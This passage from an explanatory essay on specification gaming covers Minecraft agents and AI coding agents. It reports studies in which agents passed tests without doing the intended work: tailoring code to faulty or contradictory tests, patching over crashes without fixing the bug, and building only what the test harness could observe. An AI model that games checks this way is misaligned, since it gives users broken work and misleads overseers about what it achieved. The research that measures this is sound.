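**Lingering beside the cow.** Here the success check may be sound, and the fault is in the shaping reward. The earlier calculation showed that waiting earns more reward when the cow fills enough of the view, though the only related behaviour researchers have reported in Minecraft is staring from a distance. Popov and colleagues saw very similar behaviour with the bricks. One agent held on to its brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward.

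An agent that waits until the last step and then milks the cow is harder to classify. It has followed the instruction literally, but whether it did what the user intended depends on whether they wanted the milk promptly. If the designer later removes the shaping reward and the agent still lingers, it is no longer gaming anything, because lingering is no longer rewarded, but has kept a habit it learned under the old reward.

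**Collecting surplus keys.** The two questions have the same answers here as in the milk case, so they can rule out gaming but can't distinguish a simple error from goal misgeneralization. Distinguishing them requires evidence that the agent was competently pursuing something else. The maze agents' detours for extra keys are fairly good evidence of this, and the evidence in the milk case is weaker.

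Shah and colleagues say that gaming exploits a poor choice of reward, while goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. But if the training environment is part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues propose, training mazes that never contain a surplus key are arguably a fault in the specification. Even so, collecting the surplus keys earned no reward, so it doesn't satisfy the specification.

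### Does the agent have to know about the check?

The two questions don't cover whether the agent has some internal model of what the check tests for. Some researchers think this matters, because "gaming" suggests an agent that knows the rules and looks for a way around them.

The brick is a strong argument against requiring an agent to understand how its reward works before its behaviour counts as specification gaming. Under that requirement, this standard example might not qualify. The agent received the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the positions of the bricks, but not the formula for the reward. It may have turned the brick over by chance, earned some reward and then done it more often. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising a reward" to describe this kind of process, meaning any search that tends to move toward policies with higher reward, whether or not the policies contain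 any information about how the reward works.

It is also possible to measure gaming without considering intent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, which the written specification also required. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming as the difference between the pass rates:

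$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap was often large and tended to be larger for longer programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

Honest mistakes also produce a gap, which is a problem for this measure. A programmer can get two features working separately and fail to notice that they don't work together, and a longer program has more places for that to happen. Gabor and colleagues found several genuine attempts that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, for example because the program was too slow or missed an unusual case.

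*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair faults, therefore considers intent. It counts behaviour as an exploit when the agent devises a strategy to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. For example, the agent might restore a service temporarily without fixing what brought it down. A language model reviews each attempt afterward and gives it a suspicion score, so the result depends on how well that model can infer intent.

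The difference matters once the designer repairs the check. Suppose the wool count now also requires the sheep to be alive. An agent that killed sheep only because training had reinforced it would keep killing them and failing the check until further training changed its habit. An agent that knew what the check measured might find another way to pass it. Both agents gamed the old check under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, which seems the better use of "gaming" because it relies on things people can observe. Whether an agent gamed the check deliberately is a separate question, and there is no evidence that the Minecraft agents did.

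### Is a badly chosen success item the designer's mistake?

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They note that someone only testing an algorithm could see the overturned brick as a good sign, since the agent found a new way to get the reward. Their argument is convincing for an agent that learns entirely from a wool count. If killing and shearing earn the same reward, that agent can't learn from the word "shear" to spare the sheep.

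There is also evidence that faulty checks provoke gaming. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 programming problems and access to the files containing the tests. Nine of the problems had bad tests, which accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the rules in the problem statement. The table shows how often each agent submitted a solution tailored to particular test cases instead of one that solved the problem generally:

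| Agent | 145 problems with sound tests | 9 problems with bad tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0% | 22.2% |

The right-hand column represents only four, three and two solutions, but the difference is large. For some of these problems, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. Other benchmarks have such faults too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real software projects can be too strict because their authors wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid way of solving the problem.

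But an agent doesn't have to exploit a bad check. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the written task. They told agents to follow the task description, and to stop and report any test that conflicted with it, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On smaller, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9% of the time.

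The wording of the instructions also made a big difference. With the same contradictory tests on the smaller problems, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. The models are from 2025, so the rates may be out of date, but the experiment shows that an agent can have the information it needs to do the right thing and still exploit the check.

The designer is responsible for the loophole in both cases. It makes sense to fault the agent as well only if it could tell what the instruction meant from something other than the reward. GPT-5 could, unlike an agent that had learned about sheep only from a wool count.

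### Repairing a crash without repairing the fault

In software, an instruction often names a fault to fix, and a set of tests checks the repair. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied security faults that make programs crash. The agent receives the program's code, an input that triggers the crash, and a report listing the functions that were running when the program crashed. Many earlier benchmarks accepted a repair, or patch, if the program no longer crashed on that one input.

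One of their examples comes from an interpreter for the Ruby programming language. The interpreter is supposed to pack a command's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more, but because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes didn't. A later part of the program treated them as a list anyway, read the wrong area of memory and crashed. The developers corrected the number. An agent instead added a safeguard where the crash occurred, which stopped the reported crash. But related commands could still trigger the fault, and some would now produce wrong answers without crashing.

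The example has the same three roles as the Minecraft tasks. The instruction names the crash, the agent has to find the incorrect number, and the check tests whether the program still crashes. In an older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the bug outside the functions listed in the crash report. OpenAI's Codex agent changed one of the listed functions in 64% of these tasks.

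For their own benchmark, they assembled 213 tasks of this kind and tested 11 agents. They added three kinds of check: other inputs that trigger the same fault, harmless inputs on which the program should give the same output as a correctly repaired version, and the project's existing tests. Results for five of the agents and the overall average were:

| Agent | Stopped the reported crash | Passed all checks |
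|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 45.3% |

GPT-5 scored far higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the single-crash check, but Gemini solved slightly more tasks. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the best agent improved only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

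Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the reported crash but failed the fuller checks. In 41 of them, it added an incomplete safeguard near the crash. An agent might do this because it settled for stopping the crash or because it sincerely misdiagnosed the fault. These patches count as gaming by the two questions under the old check, but they earn nothing under the new checks, so there they are just errors, like the bucket of milk. The rates apply to unusually difficult faults, because Shen and colleagues left out those that an agent could locate by following the crash report.

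A smaller experiment gives better evidence about what the agents were aiming for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse. They explicitly told the agents not to deliver it as a single demonstration program. The 222 tests had to run on a demonstration, however, because a library does nothing visible by itself.

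In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. In another 12 runs they could use the tests. They did so in 11, and each result passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of those 11, at least one of four main features, such as sorting, worked only in the demonstration. The library either lacked the feature or contained a version that the demonstration never used. When Ma and colleagues disabled the column-resizing code in one such library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run where the demonstration used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

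One agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the program that runs the tests. This is good evidence that the agent represented the check, and nobody has such evidence for the Minecraft agents. The study covers only one task and 18 runs, so it can't establish how common this is.

Ma and colleagues say that this isn't reward hacking, because the tests were honest and a correct library would pass all of them. But overturning the brick would be gaming even though stacking it properly would also earn the reward. Their results also fit the definition of a hackable pair. One agent delivered a library that passed 177 tests, and another passed 221 without delivering a library. The second agent scored higher on the tests, but someone who needed a library would choose the first agent's work.

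One can take the second question too far. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of software projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human patches that projects had accepted. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem, but others were only badly written. A badly written patch that fixes the problem has done what the instruction meant, so a rejection alone isn't evidence of gaming.

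### What carries over from Minecraft

A wool count and a single-crash test can both give the same result for the wrong action as for the right one. Shen and colleagues' extra inputs and scenes that separate the cow from the milk both address this weakness by creating situations in which the two actions give different results.

The explanation for the behaviour may not carry over. The Minecraft agents learned from the success check, so a loophole in it could directly shape what they did. The software studies tested models that had already finished training, so they can't show which earlier rewards, if any, taught the models to work toward the tests. The software agents could also read the whole instruction, and in many cases the tests, and reason about both. COPL's policy receives only a map of where the target is, so stricter wording of the kind that worked on GPT-5 would affect the policy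 only if it changed the map.

The errors that researchers have counted in Minecraft are also easier to notice than those in software. An agent that came back with milk failed the water check every time, which lowered its success rate, but a patch that only hides a crash raises the score on any benchmark that tests just for the crash.

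## How can the gap be closed, and at what cost?

An agent told to "get milk" has to work out that it should go to a cow, then that it should come away with a full bucket. A language model can help with the first step, and a better success check can help with the second. The agent can also ask the user if the instruction is unclear. These measures probably won't break a habit such as taking every bucket to a cow. Breaking that habit calls for different training scenes, such as those from counterfactual robot data or minimax regret.

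### Asking a language model what to aim at

COPL fills in the missing animal before the agent moves by asking GPT-4 what a player would aim at. Jiang and Lu tell GPT-4 to assume that the player already has the right tools and to give the most common answer if several are possible.

The prompt contains two worked examples, one about obsidian and one about milk. The milk example gives the task "Obtain milk with an empty bucket", explains that the player must use the bucket on a cow, and ends with the answer "Cow", so if GPT-4 named a cow for another milk task, it might only be copying the example.

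The instructions about wool, beef and mutton are better evidence because the prompt has no worked example for them. GPT-4 named the right animal for all three, but three answers are too few to establish an error rate, and Jiang and Lu don't report one. The answers are also basic facts about a very popular game, and a language model might be much less accurate about the contents of a particular warehouse.

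Asking GPT-4 for the most common answer can cause a new error, because its input includes the instruction but not the scene. For "get leather", it would probably return "cow". If the only animals nearby were horses, which also drop leather, the agent would have no target to approach.

### From a name to a map

COPL next has to find the cow on the screen. MineCLIP normally turns a whole image into one list of numbers. Jiang and Lu changed its last stages to produce a separate list for each patch of the image. They compare each patch with "cow" and with about 70 other common Minecraft words, such as "tree", "water" and "sky". The confidence that patch $i$ shows a cow is

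$$m_i = \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(x_i,\,\text{cow})/T}}{\sum_w e^{\,\text{sim}(x_i,\,w)/T}}$$

where $x_i$ is the list for the patch, sim is its cosine similarity to a word, $w$ runs over "cow" and all the other words, and $T$ is a constant taken from MineCLIP. A patch gets a high value only if it matches "cow" better than the alternatives. None of this needs further training.

The resulting confidence map replaces the text in the policy's input. It has the same format for every object, so a policy that has learned to approach marked patches can also approach an animal whose name it has never received. COPL had higher success and precision on new objects than the text policies, which had the same reward and training tasks, and this supports the explanation.

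The map can be wrong. Jiang and Lu tested it on 14 screenshots containing 24 objects, and it found 22. Grounded SAM, a general-purpose detector, found 14 and missed every sheep and mushroom cow. But they didn't count the patches each method marked by mistake, and they gave both methods only eight words to choose from. If the map marks a pig as a cow, COPL's policy receives no text that could reveal the mistake.

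The other drawback is that COPL discards the action, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" get the same map. GPT-4's explanation for "Harvest wool" mentions using shears without harming the sheep, and its explanation for "Collect beef" mentions killing the cow, but COPL keeps only the animal's name. Jiang and Lu avoided the conflict by training separate policies for hunting and harvesting. An agent carrying both a sword and a bucket would need some other way to choose between them.

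### Pointing at the cow

*ROCKET-1* specifies the action as well as the object. Its policy receives a mask that highlights one object in the agent's view and a separate code for the type of interaction, such as using an item or killing an animal. The same highlighted cow can therefore stand for two different tasks. Milking and feeding a cow could still produce the same mask and code, since both involve using an item on it.

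The training data came from recordings of people playing Minecraft, which log events such as kills and mined blocks. Just before such an event, the object involved is usually in the centre of the screen. A tracking model, SAM-2, starts from there and follows the object backward through earlier frames, drawing a mask over it in each one. The mask therefore marks the approach object, even if the player wanted something it would drop.

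ROCKET-1 succeeded in 95% of attempts on its 12-task benchmark when a skilled player supplied the masks, and in 82% when Molmo, a vision-language model, supplied them. STEVE-1 succeeded in 19%. The player could mark the target again at any point during an attempt, so some of ROCKET-1's advantage may come from having more help.

Whoever draws a mask also has to work out which object to highlight. To get milk, the user has to highlight the cow, because the milk doesn't exist yet. In a longer test, GPT-4o planned the steps and Molmo pointed to the objects. The task was to obtain steak, which required finding a cow and cooking the beef, and this system succeeded in 75% of 20 runs. The best competing system succeeded in 40%, but it used a different planner and a different policy, so the masks may not account for the whole difference.

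ROCKET-1 can't go to an object it hasn't seen, and it needs a steady supply of masks. When Molmo supplied a mask only every 30 frames, the success rate at hunting the correct sheep was 0%. Having SAM-2 fill in the missing masks raised the success rate to 91% but cut the speed from 9.2 to 2.4 frames per second.

In *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2026) address both problems with the next version, ROCKET-2. The user highlights an object in their own camera view, and the agent receives that picture, a mask marking the object and the type of interaction. The agent must then find the same object from its own position. To teach this, the researchers also trained it to predict where the target is in its current view and whether the target is visible. Across three tasks, the extra training raised average success from 65% to 94%.

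ROCKET-2 matched or beat ROCKET-1's best results on most of the benchmark and ran three to six times as fast. But in those tests, the object was highlighted in an image from the agent's own earlier view. The evidence for highlighting objects from other viewpoints consists mostly of demonstrations. In one, a user highlighted one of two similar trees and the agent went to the right one. In a rescue challenge set in a different simulated world, ROCKET-2 succeeded 38% of the time without training in that world, compared with 26% for the organisers' system.

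A picture can mislead the agent if it doesn't match the scene. Cai and colleagues showed ROCKET-2 a picture of a house from another Minecraft world, and it went to a similar-looking house in its own world. They present this as a sign of robustness, which it is if any similar house will do. But a user who highlights a particular cow doesn't want the agent to milk a different one that looks the same.

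### Asking a model about the scene

Another way to use a vision-language model is to ask it about what the agent sees. Chen, Mees and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Provide Promptable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model each frame with a question such as "Is there a cow in this image?" They then gave the policy the numbers the model computed while processing the image, the question and its answer, rather than the answer itself. The question is meant to bring out information that matters for the task.

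They counted successes for agents trained with different inputs:

| Input to the policy | Milking a cow | Shearing a sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Model's numbers after the question | 223.4 | 37.0 |
| Numbers from the model's image encoder only | 95.2 | 23.0 |
| Action suggested by the model | 128.6 | 26.2 |
| MineCLIP's numbers | 194.4 | 23.1 |

The question helped, since the first two rows start from the same image encoder. Knowing whether a cow was present doesn't fully explain the benefit, because a policy given a perfect answer to that question did worse.

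But this method improves perception rather than instruction following, because whoever wrote the question "Is there a cow in this image?" had already worked out that milk comes from cows. Each policy also learned only one task, so the results don't show how often an agent would take the wrong item when given a choice.

The wording of the question can introduce errors too. Chen and colleagues learned only by testing that telling the model Minecraft spiders are black helped it detect them, while telling it Minecraft cows are black and white made it worse at detecting cows. Running the model also limits the agent to about three to five decisions per second.

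### Rewards written as code

Once the agent reaches the cow, it still has to learn what to do there. A programmer or a language model can write code that rewards progress and checks the result. People can read and correct this code in a way they can't with MineCLIP's scores.

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the reward code. The code can give 1 point for success, subtract 1 for a serious failure such as dying, and add or subtract 0.1 for smaller steps. GPT-4 also reviews the code for mistakes. After the agent trains, GPT-4 reads the ends of ten failed attempts and suggests changes.

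Agents trained this way reached a cow in 56.3% of attempts, compared with 12.6% for agents rewarded only for success and 44.9% for agents rewarded with MineCLIP's scores. An attempt counted as a success if the cow was in view and less than two units away, so the experiment shows that the code helped agents find cows, but not that it helped agents milk them.

The search for diamonds shows how reward code can go wrong. GPT-4 first rewarded movement, and the agent walked back and forth, so GPT-4 changed the code to reward visiting new places. It later added a penalty for having lava in view, and the agent looked up or down to avoid seeing it. GPT-4 then had to restrict where the agent could look. In another case, unreviewed code could refer to "magma", although the game calls it "lava", so the penalty would never apply.

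Training with GPT-4's unreviewed first attempt lowered the rate at which agents found diamonds from 38.9% to 35.1%. With the review and revisions, the rate reached 45.2%. Li and colleagues could spot the faults because the agents' behaviour was obviously odd. If a check accepted milk from the wrong animal, there might never be a failed attempt for GPT-4 to read.

### Breaking a task into skills

*CODE-SHARP* divides a task into smaller skills. Each skill has a success condition and an ordered list of starting conditions, and each starting condition comes with another skill that can satisfy it. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood, stone and a nearby crafting table. If it has no wood, the program selects the skill for collecting wood. If it has wood but no stone, the program selects the skill for mining stone, which may first require a wooden pickaxe.

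The program repeats this search at every step, gives the policy the name of the skill to perform now, and rewards the agent for completing it. If the agent loses its wood, the program sends it back for more. On 22 goals in Craftax-Classic, the median success rate was 94.8%. When Bornemann and colleagues replaced the flexible search with a full list of steps fixed in advance, the median was 38.9%.

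The advantage didn't extend to every goal. CODE-SHARP's agents ate a cow in 65.7% of episodes, while agents trained with two earlier methods did so in 94.1% and 85.9%. Dividing a task into skills helps most when the task has many steps, and eating a cow takes few.

The language model also makes mistakes in the plans. One plan sent the agent into a dungeon before it had made the sword it would need there. CODE-SHARP repairs plans by trying changes to the starting conditions and the skills attached to them, then keeping whichever version succeeds most often. In a longer experiment, this raised the success rate on the repaired skills from 24.3% to 41.0%.

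This process can't reliably repair a bad success check, because it measures each version by the skill's own success condition. A skill that accepted milk from anywhere would look easy. Bornemann and colleagues used separately defined goals for their final evaluation, a sensible precaution for any system that writes its own checks.

### A staged check for "milk a cow"

The same structure suggests a better check for milking. The skill would have two starting conditions, an empty bucket in the agent's hand and a cow within reach under the crosshair. The success condition would then cover the action as well as the milk. Here is one way to write it, with made-up names for the simulator's data:

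```python
def milked_a_cow(before, action, after):
    ready = (before.held_item == "bucket"
             and before.object_in_reach == "cow")
    used = action == "use"
    filled = (
        after.count("milk_bucket") == before.count("milk_bucket") + 1
        and after.count("bucket") == before.count("bucket") - 1
    )
    return ready and used and filled
```

The function compares the game immediately before and after an action. It passes only if the agent used an empty bucket on a cow and one empty bucket became a bucket of milk. Compared with a check that only counts milk buckets, it gives these results:

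| What happens | Count of milk buckets | Staged check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent milks a cow | pass | pass |
| The agent already has milk at the start | pass | fail |
| The agent picks up a full bucket from the ground | pass | fail |
| The agent milks a mooshroom | pass | fail |
| The agent uses the bucket on a cow but gets no milk | fail | fail |
| The agent milks a cow that belongs to someone else | pass | pass |
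| The agent hits the cow, then milks it | pass | pass |

The last two rows are false successes if the user cares whose cow it is or how the agent treats it. To exclude them, the designer would have to identify the right cow and check its health. The mooshroom row could be a false failure, since someone might reasonably call a mushroom cow a cow.

The staged check would also reject a real success if the game added the milk one step after the agent used the bucket. The designer could allow a delay of a few steps, but an agent might then try to milk the cow, fail, and pick up somebody else's milk in time to pass. A similar check for "shear a sheep" would have to allow a delay, because the agent has to walk over the wool to collect it. It would still reject wool from a killed sheep, as long as it tied the wool to the use of the shears.

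The check requires data on what is under the crosshair, which a simulator can supply. A robot in a real barn would need a model to judge this from video, and such models make errors.

A stricter check doesn't make milk any easier to find, so the agent would still need some reward along the way. Paying for each stage can bring back the problem of lingering beside the cow. Suppose the agent earned 10 points every time it came within reach of a cow, and could step away and return in four steps. Doing this for a whole 200-step episode would be worth

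$$\sum_{k=1}^{50} 10 \times 0.99^{4k} \approx 211$$

which is more than the 100 points for milking at once. CODE-SHARP's rules could allow such loops, because the agent can earn the reward for an earlier skill again if it undoes its progress. They pay less for skills that the agent has mastered, which makes the loops less attractive, and Bornemann and colleagues don't report this problem. A designer could avoid it by paying for each stage only once, much as BiMI does.

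### Penalising the wrong item

In Jiang and Lu's experiments, taking the wrong item ended the episode without a reward but didn't subtract any points. An agent penalized this way loses only what it could still have earned, which may be very little early in training, when it hardly ever succeeds. Subtracting points would give it a clearer signal that the item was wrong.

The danger is that the agent stops trying. Suppose that the right item earns 100 points, the wrong one costs $c$, and the agent gets the right one with probability $p$ whenever it takes either. If we ignore discounting and shaping rewards, trying is better than doing nothing only when

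$$100p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{100+c}$$

With a penalty of 100, the agent has to be right more than half the time to gain points on average. The target-text policy's precision on "harvest water" was about 32%, so an agent with that precision would lose about 36 points per attempt on average and do better by leaving its bucket empty. With a penalty of 20, it would gain about 18 points per attempt, which would give it a reason to keep trying and perhaps learn the difference.

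A penalty for taking the wrong item can only teach an agent to avoid it if the training scenes offer that item. Some of Jiang and Lu's harvest scenes did, such as one where an agent told to harvest leaves carried shears and had sheep nearby, so it could have taken wool instead. But the only training task with a bucket was milking, so a penalty in those scenes couldn't have taught the agent to leave the cow alone when someone asked for water. Jiang and Lu don't report testing a penalty, so there is no direct evidence of how much it would help.

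The closest evidence is from the diamond search. With the full set of rewards from Auto MC-Reward, including the lava penalty, agents escaped from lava in 70.0% of cases, up from 46.8% before training. Agents rewarded only for success had the lowest death rate, 1.5%, but they mostly got stuck and almost never found a diamond. Counting only mistakes would have made them look like the best agents. The lava experiment also suggests tying a penalty to what the agent takes, because a penalty for having the wrong animal in view could teach it to look away.

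### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user knows the missing information. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated robot that receives instructions such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. The answers come from a language model that knows which cup the user wants.

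They trained a small vision-language model by reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for finishing the task, completing intermediate steps and asking questions that narrowed down the choice, and lost points for asking too many. They tested it in new homes, first with familiar kinds of task and then with tasks that needed more questions than those in training:

| System | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new tasks | Questions asked per question needed, familiar tasks |
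|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with rewards | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 |
| Trained on example solutions | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, using camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, with a full written description of the home and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 |

Agents that could not ask questions did little better than chance. GPT-4o did very well when it had a complete description and a few examples (last row), which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in exploring the home and recognising objects. Newer models may also do better from images.

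Asking questions takes the user's time. The best trained agent asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary, so a task that needed two questions would take about five. When Ramrakhya and colleagues set a stricter limit during training, the agents asked fewer questions but succeeded less often. Their tasks all seem to have been ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the agent would question a user who had already been clear.

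An agent rewarded only for success didn't learn to ask questions, and its success rate was 0%. Adding rewards for intermediate steps, but not for useful questions, raised the rate to 34.9% on familiar tasks. So a designer who wants an agent to ask questions has to reward good ones directly, which adds another reward that could be wrong.

Questions about colour, location and size could help an agent choose between two cows, but not find out whether the user wanted milk or beef, and the robot in this study had no way to ask that. "Get milk" also isn't ambiguous to the user. An agent that doesn't know where milk comes from could ask, but one that takes every bucket to a cow out of habit has no reason to think it needs to.

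The robot also chose from ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object, instead of controlling its own joints. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combined questions with direct control of a robot, and they report that it did significantly better than existing methods on 11 real-world tasks. But they also found that training a model to control the robot could completely erase its ability to hold a conversation, so an agent that got better at fetching a cup could no longer be able to ask which cup the user meant.
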